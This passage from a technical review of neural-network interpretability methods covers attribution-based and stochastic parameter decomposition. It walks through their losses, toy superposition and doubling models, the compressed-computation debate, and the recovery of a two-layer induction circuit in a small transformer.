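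The training procedure also gave APD some help by requiring the active components to match the activations after the ReLU in the MLP layers, as well as the final output. A component that has to reproduce a feature's activations in both layers needs reading weights in both. The loss on the final output already favours merging the halves when few components can be active, but this experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of matching the activations.

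The two-layer results were less clean than the one-layer results. More components represented two features, and some features again needed several components. Both problems nearly disappeared when the group limited each component to rank one in each weight matrix. A component for two features generally needs rank two, so it could no longer carry both functions completely. The rank limit also let APD use a smaller $k$ without packing functions together, although hardly any function remained divided between components even at $k = 1.28$. The limit suits the doubling task but would not suit a mechanism that needs a higher rank.

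### A network built by hand

Training decides how the two-layer model divides each function, so the correct components have to be inferred. Braun and colleagues also built a network for which they knew the answer in advance. It computes four curves of the form

$$F_i(x)=a_i\cos(b_ix+c_i)+d_i\sin(e_ix+f_i)+g_i,$$

with random coefficients and $x$ between 0 and 5. Each curve has a control bit that is on 5% of the time, and the output is the sum of the curves whose bits are on. Ten neurons together approximate each curve by straight segments, and no neuron serves more than one curve. The group chose the neurons at random, so those for one curve usually lay in both layers.

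Every neuron reads $x$ and its curve's control bit and writes to the same output. No neuron uses a result from another, so the network is a pure case of parallel sharing. The correct decomposition has four components, each containing all the weights for one curve, whichever layer they are in.

APD came close to this. Its four components reproduced the curves almost perfectly, and most of the weights in each belonged to a single curve. But some output weights ended up in the wrong component, as described earlier, and some components had weights where the network had none. Since the components are trained to sum to the network, these extra weights have to cancel out.

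The group hand-picked this run from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions. Small changes to the settings produced very different decompositions, and Sharkey told Filan that gradients did not work especially well on the hand-set weights. The experiment therefore shows that APD can find a known mechanism in two layers, but not that it does so reliably.

### Does the model really compute 100 functions?

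The task had 100 functions to compute, so the group took the "ground truth" for the trained models to be 100 mechanisms. Sharkey was cautious about the term, and suggested to Filan that even a network someone has designed may have no single true explanation, only a shorter one that people prefer to longer ones. He said the researchers could define the smallest set of components in the doubling models because they controlled so much of the data.

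Finding one component per feature is therefore a weaker result than it may seem. When a single feature is active, the network needs only the part of $W_{in}$ that reads it, regardless of what the neurons compute next. Sparse data would favour dividing $W_{in}$ by feature even if the network computed something other than 100 ReLU functions. The correct division of $W_{out}$ is less obvious, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges some initial uncertainty about which mechanisms to expect there.

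Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons, by relying on sparse inputs. Braun and colleagues suspected that their model depended less on sparsity than this would require, so they called what it did "compressed computation" instead. Stefan Heimersheim, one of the researchers behind APD, then investigated the question with three others and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026).

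They started from the first term of the model's output, $W_E^\top W_E\,x$, which is close to $x$ but not equal to it. Define the difference as

$$M=I-W_E^\top W_E .$$

The residual stream supplies $x-Mx$, and the complete output should be $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the MLP has to produce

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx .$$

The diagonal of $M$ is zero because every feature direction has length 1. The other entries are small random overlaps between features, so each output of the MLP should include a little of every other active input, which was an unintended part of the task.

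The mixing term $Mx$ was the source of the model's advantage. Bhagat and colleagues trained an ordinary one-layer MLP directly on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$ and reproduced the original results. With $M=0$ and sparse inputs, the MLP no longer beat the naive loss of 0.083. As they increased the size of a random $M$ from zero, the loss fell steadily, and it rose again only when $M$ became large. When they trained a network with $M$ and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level, so the mixing did more than help training find a good solution.

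A calculation shows why a task that looks harder can have a lower loss. Suppose only one feature is active and its value is positive. For each such feature, the 50 neurons have a fixed pattern of activations, scaled by the feature's value. Across all 100 features, the map from features to outputs is therefore a matrix of rank at most 50, which should equal $I+M$. If $M=0$, the target is the identity matrix, which has 100 singular values of 1. A matrix of rank 50 can match at most 50 of them, so sharing neurons between features cannot give a lower squared error than ignoring 50 features.

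With $M$ present, some singular values are above 1 and others below. The network can cover the 50 largest and miss only the smaller ones. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, this gives a loss of roughly 0.065, including the errors on negative inputs. Trained networks reach about 0.06. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' reading and writing directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where $M$ has positive eigenvalues.

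Their account is incomplete in two ways. First, the weights they constructed from $M$ by matrix factorisation, without training an MLP, beat the naive loss but did not match the trained network. Second, the naive loss of 0.083 is strictly correct only for the task without mixing, and they did not work out the loss for a naive solution adapted to $M$. By the same calculation that gives 0.083, assigning one neuron to each of 50 features would give a loss of about 0.11 with $M$ present, so correcting the comparison should only widen the gap.

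Bhagat and colleagues analysed only one layer, but the two-layer model has the same embedding, so its two layers together also have to produce $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$. The model's success is therefore not evidence that networks compute 100 functions on 50 neurons by superposition. The APD component for feature $i$ is better described as the weights that produce the network's response to that feature than as a clean copy of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, because the response depends partly on $M$.

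The response is still spread over many neurons. Bhagat and colleagues saw this in their one-layer models, where combinations of neurons represented every feature at about 70% strength. In the two-layer model, the neurons that respond lie in both layers, and APD collected their weights into one component. The ablation results also hold, because they compare the components with the trained network, not with an ideal solution to the task. APD found units that span layers, but they are not the units of computation in superposition that the model seemed to contain.

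A better test may now be available for one layer. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removes the residual connection, and with it $M$, and trains the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. If the network responds to every feature at half strength, the squared error on the active feature is 0.25, and leakage into the other outputs adds at least another 0.25, which is no better on average than ignoring half the features. With the fourth power, the error on the active feature is only about 0.06 and the small leaks add almost nothing, while the error on an ignored feature is still 1.

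Their network handled all 100 features about equally well, and its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than the naive solution's. When trained with squared error instead, the same network learned half the features and ignored the rest. In the version trained with fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to ten to twelve features. Rebuilding the network from this pattern and three adjustable numbers raised the loss by only 13%, so the main mechanism is well understood.

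Separate experiments also confirm that the choice of loss can decide whether a network keeps all its features readable. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks on a related task and measured how much each feature interferes with the others when a linear map reads them out. Training with squared error left at least 18 times the theoretical minimum of interference, whereas training with fourth-power error came within 0.02% of the minimum. Random codes also come close to that minimum, so the fourth-power result is little evidence of how cleverly the network arranges its features.

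Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and its successor on their network. This would finally give these methods a test case in which a trained network computes in superposition by a known mechanism. However, the network has only one hidden layer, and they leave open whether the same solution appears in deeper networks.

### One step in two layers

Both two-layer tests involve parallel sharing, which is exact in the hand-built network and nearly exact in the trained one. Neither contains a sequential mechanism like the earlier example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, so APD could pass both tests and still merge two successive steps that a researcher would want to see separately.

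Filan raised a related objection, that the experiments seemed to be more about how networks represent features than about the mechanisms that act on them. Sharkey shared the concern. He said the group had wanted to start with simple cases where representations and mechanisms coincide, and had found it harder to train networks that take several computational steps and still be reasonably sure of the right answer.

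## June 2025: rank-one pieces confined to single matrices

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces APD's whole-network components with much smaller pieces, each within a single weight matrix. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey did most of the work at Apollo Research and published it in June 2025 from Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. The change made the method easier to train and reduced the compute it needs, and it let the group decompose a three-layer network that had been too difficult for APD. But a piece can no longer contain weights from two layers, so training cannot return the doubling of $x$ as one unit, and someone has to work out afterwards which pieces belong together.

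### Splitting each matrix separately

SPD writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top .$$

Subcomponent $c$ of matrix $l$ reads the direction $V_c^l$ and writes the direction $U_c^l$. The researcher chooses the number of subcomponents, $C$, which can be larger than the rank of the matrix. In the two-layer test model, each input matrix has a rank of at most 25, but the group started with 400 subcomponents for each. Features in superposition outnumber the available dimensions, so giving each feature its own subcomponent requires more subcomponents than the matrix's rank.

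A subcomponent is still a vector in parameter space. Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that it is written as one matrix, with implicit zeros in all the others. Adding subcomponents from different matrices therefore gives a component that spans layers. For the doubling of $x$, the sum of the four pieces is the component that APD would ideally find, but SPD's training never adds them.

Rank-one subcomponents take much less memory than APD's components. Each subcomponent of a 25-by-1,000 matrix takes 1,025 numbers, so 400 for each of the four matrices take about 1.6 million, while APD's 200 components for the same network take 20 million at full rank. The gap is wider for larger networks. In the language model whose 10,000 whole-network components would contain 280 billion numbers, the largest matrices are 768 by 3,072, so 10,000 subcomponents would contain at most about 38 million.

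### Causal importance and random masks

APD used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component. SPD instead ablates subcomponents during training and checks whether the output changes. To do this, it uses causal importance, written $g_c^l(x)$, a number from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent on each input $x$. An importance of 0 means that ablating the subcomponent by any amount leaves the output unchanged, and an importance of 1 means that any ablation changes it. At 0.95, ablating the subcomponent by up to 5% is harmless.

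To test these values, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask between its importance and 1:

$$m_c^l=g_c^l(x)+\big(1-g_c^l(x)\big)\,r_c^l,\qquad r_c^l\in[0,1].$$

The masked matrix is then $\sum_c m_c^l\,U_c^l(V_c^l)^\top$. The importances are correct if the network with masked matrices gives the original output for every choice of the numbers $r_c^l$. There are infinitely many choices, so at every training step SPD draws a new value for each $r_c^l$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

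In the doubling example, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the masks on layer 1's reading and writing pieces, and $m_3$ and $m_4$ those on layer 2's. For positive $x$ the output is

$$x\,(1+0.6\,m_1m_2)(1+0.25\,m_3m_4).$$

This equals $2x$ for all permitted masks only if every mask is fixed at 1, so all four importances must be 1. For negative $x$, both neurons stay off regardless of the masks, so all four importances can be 0.

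The random masks also provide the test that APD lacked. If SPD were applied to the fake decomposition made of specialist networks, it would add random fractions of the unused specialists and of the leftover component, which would make the output wrong.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within one matrix. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. Four rank-one pieces could each copy one of four axes, 45 degrees apart, so that a vector along any axis would need only one active piece. But the four pieces add up to twice the identity matrix, so the decomposition would also need filler that subtracts one identity matrix. With random masks on the filler and the three unused pieces, the copy along the original axis could be anywhere from zero to twice the correct length. Two perpendicular pieces that are always active avoid this, and SPD favors them even though they use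 one more piece per input.

Sampling is still weaker than checking every combination. If 20 subcomponents are unimportant on an input, the chance that all 20 masks fall below 0.1 in the same draw is one in $10^{20}$. A decomposition can therefore do well on random masks but fail on rare combinations. The third method, VPD, was designed to reduce this weakness.

### Predicting importance

Measuring every importance directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains small networks to predict them. Each subcomponent has its own MLP, with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons in most of the experiments. The MLP's only input is the number $V_c^l\cdot a^l(x)$, where $a^l(x)$ is the activation vector that enters the matrix in the original network. This number measures how strongly the activation vector points along the direction that the subcomponent reads. A final function clips the prediction at 0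 and 1, with slight slopes beyond those limits so that training does not stall there.

These predictors help find the decomposition but are not part of the explanation. If a sparse autoencoder used a very elaborate function to detect features, one might suspect that the function, rather than the network, had computed them. In SPD, an importance value only sets the lower limit of a random mask, so the predictor has little opportunity to perform the network's computation. The group therefore considered SPD compatible with any way of predicting importance, and chose these MLPs because they were simple and needed little compute.

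Four losses train the subcomponents and the predictors together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} .$$

The faithfulness loss works as in APD. The stochastic loss masks every matrix at once and compares the result with the original output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\Big(f\big(x\,|\,W'(x,r^{(s)})\big),\,f(x\,|\,W)\Big).$$

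$W'$ stands for the masked matrices, $D$ measures the distance between outputs, and $S$ is the number of random draws. One draw per training step was enough. Since a run with thousands of random masks gives a noisy signal, the layerwise loss repeats the comparison with only one matrix masked at a time. Despite the name, it also measures the error at the network's final output. If the subcomponents sum to the original weights, masking one matrix is a special case of masking all of them, so this loss should make training less noisy without changing the best solution.

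These three losses alone would allow a useless answer, in which every importance is 1 and SPD never ablates anything. The importance loss prevents this by penalising every value above zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}\big|g_c^l(x)\big|^p .$$

Most of the experiments used $p = 2$. In a sparse autoencoder, this penalty would reward needless splitting, because replacing one feature with activation 1 by two with activation ½ lowers the sum of squares from 1 to ½. Splitting a necessary subcomponent in SPD instead doubles the penalty, because both halves are necessary and each has an importance near 1.

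### Why SPD is cheaper and steadier

SPD saves running time as well as memory because it drops the gradient attributions, which needed a separate backward pass for every output. In the two-layer model, an SPD step runs the original network once, the fully masked network once, and a partly masked network once for each of the four matrices. The number of runs grows with the number of matrices because of the layerwise loss, but it no longer depends on the number of outputs.

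The researchers gave several reasons why training is also less fragile, the most important being that nobody has to choose $k$. The coefficient $\beta_3$ takes over the role of $k$, and the group found training much less sensitive to its value. They argued that without noise or interference from inactive mechanisms, any positive $\beta_3$ would make the desired decomposition the best solution. Real networks do not meet those conditions, so $\beta_3$ still needs tuning. For a network whose mechanisms are unknown, the group suggested inserting a known one, such as an identity matrix, and checking whether SPD recovers it.

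Top-k selection also caused sudden jumps during training, because a tiny change in an attribution could switch a component on or off. Components that APD dropped on an input received no gradient from the minimality loss on that input, so that loss could not correct them. In SPD, even a subcomponent with importance 0 usually has a mask above 0, so gradients can reach it.

The third improvement is that SPD avoids shrinking its pieces. APD penalised the singular values of its components, which made them too weak and worked against the requirement that they sum to the network. SPD's pieces have rank one from the start, so it does not need that penalty. Its importance penalty can push an importance value from 1 down to 0.95, but this only slightly widens the range of masks and does not shrink the weights.

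### What the smaller pieces give up

In APD, one switch turned a component's weights on or off in every layer at once. SPD has a separate mask for each subcomponent. The stochastic loss runs all the masked layers together, so it tests whether they work in combination. But no loss depends on whether subcomponents in different layers are important on the same inputs.

Sharing a function between layers also increases the penalty. For each positive $x$, the two-layer version of doubling needs four subcomponents with importance 1, whereas a single layer would need two. SPD therefore favors single layers as APD does, but through importance instead of rank. Neither method can move a function into one layer, but SPD can lower the importance values. If a function is spread over many layers, each layer's piece adds only a little to the output but incurs as large a penalty as a piece that computes the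 whole function. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges that both methods favor mechanisms in individual layers and that a better loss may be possible.

Separate masks can also make unnecessary pieces look necessary. Suppose that on some inputs layer 1 adds $0.5x$ to an output and layer 2 independently subtracts $0.5x$. Removing both contributions changes nothing, but removing only one leaves an error of $0.5x$. Because the masks vary independently, SPD has to give all of these pieces an importance of 1. If the pieces formed one component with a single mask, that component could have an importance of 0. Bushnaq and colleagues make the general point that requiring every combination of unimportant subcomponents to be removable is stricter than requiring this of whole components.

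Another limitation is the information available to the predictors. In the sequential example, layer 1 computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and layer 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h+c-1)$. When $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, the output is 0 whatever happens to $h$, so layer 1's pieces are unnecessary. But the predictor for layer 1's reading piece receives only $a+b$, which is 2 whether $c$ is 0 or 1. It must therefore give the same importance in both cases, and that importance has to be high if $c$ is 1 reasonably often.

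If $c$ is 1 half the time, layer 1's pieces will therefore appear important about twice as often as layer 2's, although the network needs both on exactly the same inputs. In this example, the mistake would happen to separate two steps that a researcher may want to distinguish, but in other cases it could hide that two layers work together. The researchers recognised that their predictors might need information from later layers and might leave some pieces active unnecessarily. They suggested predictors that use information from the whole network.

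They also mentioned a different kind of subcomponent, which would have rank one in each matrix but span every matrix in every layer. One such subcomponent could hold all four read-write pairs for doubling $x$. It would have a single mask, and its importance would count once instead of four times. The idea resembles the rank-limited version of APD that had worked well on the two-layer model, but they did not try it with SPD's losses. In a deep network, each such subcomponent would need a pair of directions for every matrix, even if the mechanism used only one matrix, which would reduce the memory saving.

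Two months before SPD, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* took nearly the opposite approach to layers, with Brianna Chrisman, working with Bushnaq and Sharkey, looking for directions that can cover the whole weight vector. For each input, their method computes how small changes to the weights would move the output towards or away from that of another, randomly chosen input. It then learns a set of directions, each of low rank in every matrix, such that a few of them reconstruct this gradient. In a toy network with four hidden layers that squares five numbers, each of the five directions corresponded to one number throughout the network, so there was no need to join pieces from different layers. The reconstruction error was 32%, probably in large part because the settings allowed less than one direction per input on average. However, the directions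 do not have to sum to the network's weights. They describe which weight changes would alter an output, which does not by itself show that the weights along those directions compute it. The method also relies on gradients, with the risks already described for APD, and on real models the group applied it only to single blocks to limit memory and computation.

### Superposition and a hidden identity matrix

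SPD did better than APD on the small networks that store features in superposition. With five features in two dimensions, the researchers started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the five columns of the weight matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The cosine similarity between the matching subcomponents and columns was 1.000, both here and with 40 features in ten dimensions. The subcomponents' lengths averaged 99% and 101% of the correct values in the two networks, compared with 89% and 94% for APD.

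The group then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix between the network's two steps, so that the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,Wx+b)$. The identity matrix doesn't change the output, but a decomposition still has to account for it. SPD found five subcomponents for $W$ and two for the identity matrix, and the larger network gave the corresponding result. APD did not find the right mechanisms in this model.

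The identity matrix cannot be split into five pieces that each handle one feature alone, because the pieces must sum to the weights. Five rank-one pieces along the five feature directions add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so each would have to shrink to 40% of its strength. When a feature was active, its piece would then supply only 40% of the vector, and the other pieces would have to supply the rest. Two pieces are enough if both are always active. Their directions are arbitrary, because many pairs of rank-one matrices sum to the identity matrix. The two pieces have a meaning only together, and they can be recognised as a pair because both are active on almost every input.

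### The disagreement over output matrices

In the one-layer doubling model, SPD separated only the input matrix by feature. Like APD, it divided $W_{in}$ into 100 pieces, one per feature, and each piece connected its feature to the neurons with almost the same weights as the network itself. The group had supplied exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix in this experiment, so SPD could not have found more. APD had also divided the output matrix $W_{out}$ by feature, but SPD split it into 50 pieces, many of which were active whichever feature was present. The researchers interpreted the 50 pieces as a single rank-50 component that made up the entire matrix.

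After seeing this result, they concluded that APD had divided $W_{out}$ incorrectly because $k$ was poorly chosen. They noted that SPD's components were less shrunken, matched the network's neuron contributions more closely and did not carry parts of secondary features. They also thought the result fitted a theory of computation in superposition that was still unpublished.

The closer match is weaker evidence than it looks. Braun and colleagues calculated the contributions for an APD component using that component's own share of $W_{out}$. The SPD researchers instead combined each piece of $W_{in}$ with the whole of $W_{out}$. This tests the division of $W_{in}$, but it cannot show whether $W_{out}$ should be divided, and it avoids any error that dividing $W_{out}$ would introduce.

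Counting dimensions gives a better argument. The 100 features have independent directions in a residual stream of width 1,000, so each feature has a reading direction that responds to it and to none of the other 99. $W_{in}$ can therefore be divided by feature without error. $W_{out}$ reads from only 50 neurons. If it were split into 100 rank-one pieces, one per feature, each writing in the right direction for its feature, the pieces would have to sum to a matrix of rank 50. On average, each could then supply only $50/100$, or half, of the output its feature needs. This is the same limit that gave $2/5$ for the identity matrix. The missing half would have to come from pieces for other features, so SPD could no longer ablate those pieces. No nonlinearity follows $W_{out}$ in this network to remove the error.

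By SPD's criterion, leaving $W_{out}$ whole is the better answer. APD could return a different one because it never tested arbitrary combinations of components. But SPD's criterion leaves some room for judgement, because it balances accuracy against the number of active pieces. When the researchers set $\beta_3$ too high, SPD also divided $W_{out}$ into about one piece per feature. Many of these pieces had small importance values for other features too, the values for their own features fell well below 1, and the reconstruction errors were high. So the two methods differ partly in how much error they allow to get a description by feature.

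This changes the ideal decomposition of deeper models. APD's ideal component for a feature contained the feature's reading and writing weights in both layers. If SPD's decomposition is correct, the feature's own component contains only reading weights, and the writing weights belong to a component that all features share.

### Two and three layers

The researchers next applied SPD to the two-layer model in which APD had found components with weights in both layers. They also trained a three-layer version with 102 features and 51 neurons. APD had struggled with models of more than two layers because it was very sensitive to its settings.

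| Model | Features | Neurons per layer | Initial subcomponents per matrix | Active set in each input matrix | Output matrices together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one layer | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100, one per feature | rank 50 |
| two layers | 100 | 25 | 400 | 100, one per feature | rank 50 |
| three layers | 102 | 17 | 500 | 102, one per feature | rank 51 |

In both deeper models, every input matrix had one subcomponent for each feature, connected to the neurons in that layer with weights close to the network's own. The group had supplied about four or five times as many subcomponents as features, which makes this a stronger result than in the one-layer model. SPD also compared only final outputs, whereas APD's test on two layers had required components to match activations inside the network.

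In the two-layer model, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were systematically slightly larger than the network's. The researchers saw no such skew with one layer or three. They could not explain it, but suspected poor settings. The subcomponents have to sum to the network's weights, so if some are too strong, either others must compensate or an error must remain in the sum. Because of the skew, ablating a subcomponent may remove slightly more than the network's own response to the corresponding feature.

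The results for both deeper models also depended on the random seed, which sets the subcomponents' initial values. The group suspected that some starting points were unfavourable and left the question for later work. They did not say how often a run failed, so it is hard to judge how reliably SPD finds these pieces. The three-layer model also needed larger predictors, with 128 hidden neurons instead of 16. The group trained it for 200,000 steps, although it settled after about 70,000.

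The number of active pieces depends on the threshold for counting a piece as active. The *SPD paper report*, the researchers' record of their training runs, notes that many pieces in the three-layer model had importance values slightly above zero. These pieces had little influence on the masked network, but they counted as active when the threshold was zero. Later versions of the code used a higher threshold, such as 0.1. Anyone who groups pieces by when they are active also has to choose a threshold.

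### Who joined the layers

The researchers concluded from the two-layer result that SPD "can identify mechanisms that span multiple layers". Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, which announced the method, also reported success on three-layer networks with such mechanisms. SPD found the pieces within each layer, but people connected them across layers.

The researchers grouped subcomponents across layers through the way they displayed the results. They gave the network one feature at a time, with a value of 0.75, and recorded the importance of every subcomponent. For each matrix separately, they then went through the list of features and matched each to the subcomponent with the highest importance. The display groups the subcomponents for feature 42 in layers 1 and 2, for example, because both respond to that feature. The researchers already had the list of features because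 they had designed the task. They said that the grouping was implicit and easy only because they knew the mechanisms, and that other networks would need a clustering algorithm.

Such an algorithm would probably have found the same groups for the input matrices, because pieces for the same feature are important together far more often than pieces for different features. Each feature is present on 1% of inputs. When feature 42 is present, its pieces in both layers are important, while the piece for any other given feature has only a 1% chance of being important too.

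It is less certain that each group is one mechanism, because sparse features favour this division of the input matrices whatever the neurons do next. If layer 1 doubled feature 42 and layer 2 used it for an unrelated calculation, both layers would still have a piece that becomes important when feature 42 is present. Pieces that become important for the same feature therefore need not share a function. In this network, the evidence that they do comes mainly from the design of the task and from the fact that both layers contribute to the same output.

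The evidence is weakest for the output matrices, which are the immediate basis for the claim about multiple layers. In the two-layer model, each output matrix has rank 25, and the pieces of both matrices were active for every feature. The researchers therefore counted them as one component of rank 50 spread over two layers. But any two sets of pieces that are always active will co-activate, even if they are unrelated. The total rank adds no further evidence, because it equals the number of neurons in the network, 50 with two layers and 51 with three.

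Suppose a network used a matrix like the hidden identity in an early layer and an unrelated rotation in a later one, both on every input. Merging components that are active together would combine the two, and a researcher would see one mechanism spanning two layers where the network performs two separate steps. In the doubling model, there is a reason to consider both output matrices together, because they write to the same 100 outputs. We know this from the architecture and the task, and co-activation provides no further evidence.

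SPD's toy results therefore support a narrower claim than the researchers made. In networks with parallel sharing, SPD can recover each layer's part of a known response, and when features are sparse, the parts are easy to match by when they are active. The experiments on the two deeper models don't test whether SPD can distinguish one function shared between layers from two functions with the same trigger. Goodfire acknowledged that SPD still required a clustering step and that the researchers had tested it only "on models where we know what to look for".

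## Late 2025: an induction circuit in a small transformer

The doubling models contain only parallel sharing, but transformers also have sequential mechanisms. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which repeats patterns from earlier in a text. In November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, by Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith, applied SPD to a two-layer transformer with an induction circuit. They found pieces for both steps of the circuit, but each piece still belonged to a single matrix. They joined the pieces by comparing them with the circuit they expected.

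### How the circuit predicts a token

When a token A that was earlier followed by B appears again in a text, an induction circuit predicts that B will follow. In the sequence C A B D A, it must make this prediction at the fifth token. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, point out that B and the second A have no information in common at first, so a single attention layer cannot make this prediction.

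An attention head has three matrices that turn each token's residual stream into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The head uses these weights to sum the values, and an output matrix writes the result to the residual stream of the token that supplied the query. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

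The first step happens at B, in layer 1. B's query encodes its position and matches the key of the position just before it, so B attends to A. The head then copies A's identity from A's value into B's stream. The stream now contains B's identity and, in a separate direction, the information that A came before it.

The second step happens at the final A, in layer 2. Its query carries A's identity, while the keys carry the copies that layer 1 made. Only the key at B matches, so the final A attends to B. B's value carries B's own identity, and the network predicts B.

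Muşat and colleagues saw both steps in the weights of a trained transformer with two attention layers and one head in each. They then simplified the architecture to three weight matrices and found that three numbers, one per matrix, accounted for the circuit. When they trained only those three numbers, the circuit emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner. The finished circuit is therefore a single vector in parameter space with weights in all three matrices, so it makes sense to ask whether a decomposition can return it as one component. That component would have a high rank. Each number scales a full-rank block of its matrix because the circuit has to work for any item, whichever direction represents it.

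*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second form of the circuit that makes the same prediction. An earlier head attends from the final A to the first A and copies its position back. The later head then attends one position further on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports this form in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Christensen and Riggs Smith's network could not use this form because its position encoding affects only queries and keys, so the values contain no position to copy.

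### Why parallel sharing is an easier test

The induction circuit needs both of its steps to work, unlike the doubling of $x$ shared between two layers, where either layer can do part of the job alone. Without layer 1's query, all of that layer's scores become equal, and each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. If B is the 20th token, it receives 1/20 of A's value and the next token receives 1/21, so layer 2 can barely distinguish them. Removing layer 2's query also destroys the prediction, just as removing either step did in the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$.

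A useful decomposition therefore has to reproduce the output and also preserve the intermediate result, the copy of A at B. Token positions add a difficulty that the doubling models did not have, because one mechanism now needs different weights at different tokens. Even within a single head, the query and the key it matches usually come from different tokens.

### Importance that depends on the other tokens

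SPD's importance predictors had to change for this because each one received information about a single activation vector, which in a transformer belongs to a single token. Christensen and Riggs Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". At "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first, but a predictor that processes each token separately gives both the same importance if their activations are the same. This is a particular problem for value matrices, since two identical values can receive very different amounts of attention.

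They placed a small attention layer with one head in front of the predictors. If $x_n$ is the activation vector at position $n$, the importance of subcomponent $c$ in matrix $l$ is

$$g^l_{c,n}=\sigma_H\big(\gamma^l_c(\bar x_n)\big),\qquad \bar x_n=\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{q_nK^\top+r_n}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V\Big)\oplus x_n .$$

$q_n$, $K$ and $V$ are the small layer's own query, keys and values, $d_k$ is the dimension of each key, and $r_n$ contains learned adjustments for the distance between tokens. The symbol $\oplus$ joins the result and $x_n$ end to end. As before, each subcomponent has its own MLP, $\gamma^l_c$, and $\sigma_H$ limits the result to between 0 and 1. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, adding the small layer reduced training speed from 9 or 10 steps per second to 6.

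The new predictor can take account of the surrounding tokens, but like the old one it has no information from later layers.

The researchers kept SPD's losses and added one that sets every mask exactly to its importance, which helped training converge.

### Sixteen pieces in six matrices

Each training sequence had 64 tokens. Two were copies of a special marker, one at a random place and one at the end, and the others came at random from a vocabulary of 128. The network had to predict the token that followed the first marker, so the marker plays the part of A and that token is B. The network had one attention head per layer, no MLP layers and a residual stream of width 16. Christensen and Riggs Smith trained it for 100,000 steps, counting only the error on the final prediction, and then decomposed it for another 100,000 steps with 100 subcomponents per matrix.

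Their results cover the query, key and value matrices of both layers:

| Matrix | Token where its pieces are needed | Different pieces used | Average active at that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 1 query | B | 1 | 1.00 |
| layer 1 key | first A | 1 | 1.00 |
| layer 1 value | first A | 1 | 1.00 |
| layer 2 query | final A | 1 | 1.00 |
| layer 2 key | B | 1 | 1.00 |
| layer 2 value | B | 11 | 5.05 |

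The pieces were active almost only where the known circuit needs them. The main exception was the layer 1 key piece, which was also active at 18% of the unrelated positions. It may be necessary at some of them, because every key affects how softmax divides the attention.

To check the first step, the researchers removed the position information from B's query in layer 1 but left it in A's key. B's attention to A fell from 1.0 to 0.09, so this step depends on position. The layer 2 query and key make the final A attend to B, so the researchers matched them to the second step. They explained that the model uses 11 value pieces because it must distinguish B from 127 other possible tokens, which a single direction could not do. About five of these pieces are active at a time, so they do not correspond to individual tokens.

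With only the important pieces active, the network's predictions were almost identical to the original ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match, was about 0.0001. SPD also needed fewer rank-one pieces than a method that repeatedly compared the weakest singular directions and dropped the one whose removal did the least harm.

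The attention patterns matched less well in layer 1, with a divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in layer 2. Perhaps the original network attends to the preceding token at many positions. The task uses the result only at B, so SPD would not need to preserve it elsewhere.

This network performs only a special case of induction. With one query piece and one key piece, the score between two tokens is the product of one number from each token and a constant. Changing the query token can then only rescale all the scores together or flip their signs, so 128 different query tokens could not each select a different match. One piece is enough here because layer 2 only has to find the token that followed the marker, and layer 1's value only has to indicate that a token was the marker. If A could be any token, the researchers' explanation for the 11 pieces in layer 2 would also apply to layer 1's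 value matrix.

### One mechanism or several pieces

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* concludes that SPD recovers the expected two-step circuit. SPD recovered the parts of the circuit in each matrix, and the prediction error shows that they work together. But SPD's output didn't link the parts in layer 1 to those in layer 2, or even a query part to the key part in the same head. Christensen and Riggs Smith made those links because they knew which token each step should involve.

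The table shows that a simple rule could not easily replace that knowledge. For example, a rule that groups pieces active at the same token would put layer 1's query with layer 2's key and value, and would separate each query from the key it matches. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own clustering method.

Grouping by whole sequences would join the two steps, except for the 11 value pieces, since different tokens need different sets of them. But the steps would be joined only because every training sequence needs both, so even a perfect grouping could not show whether the network has one mechanism or two.

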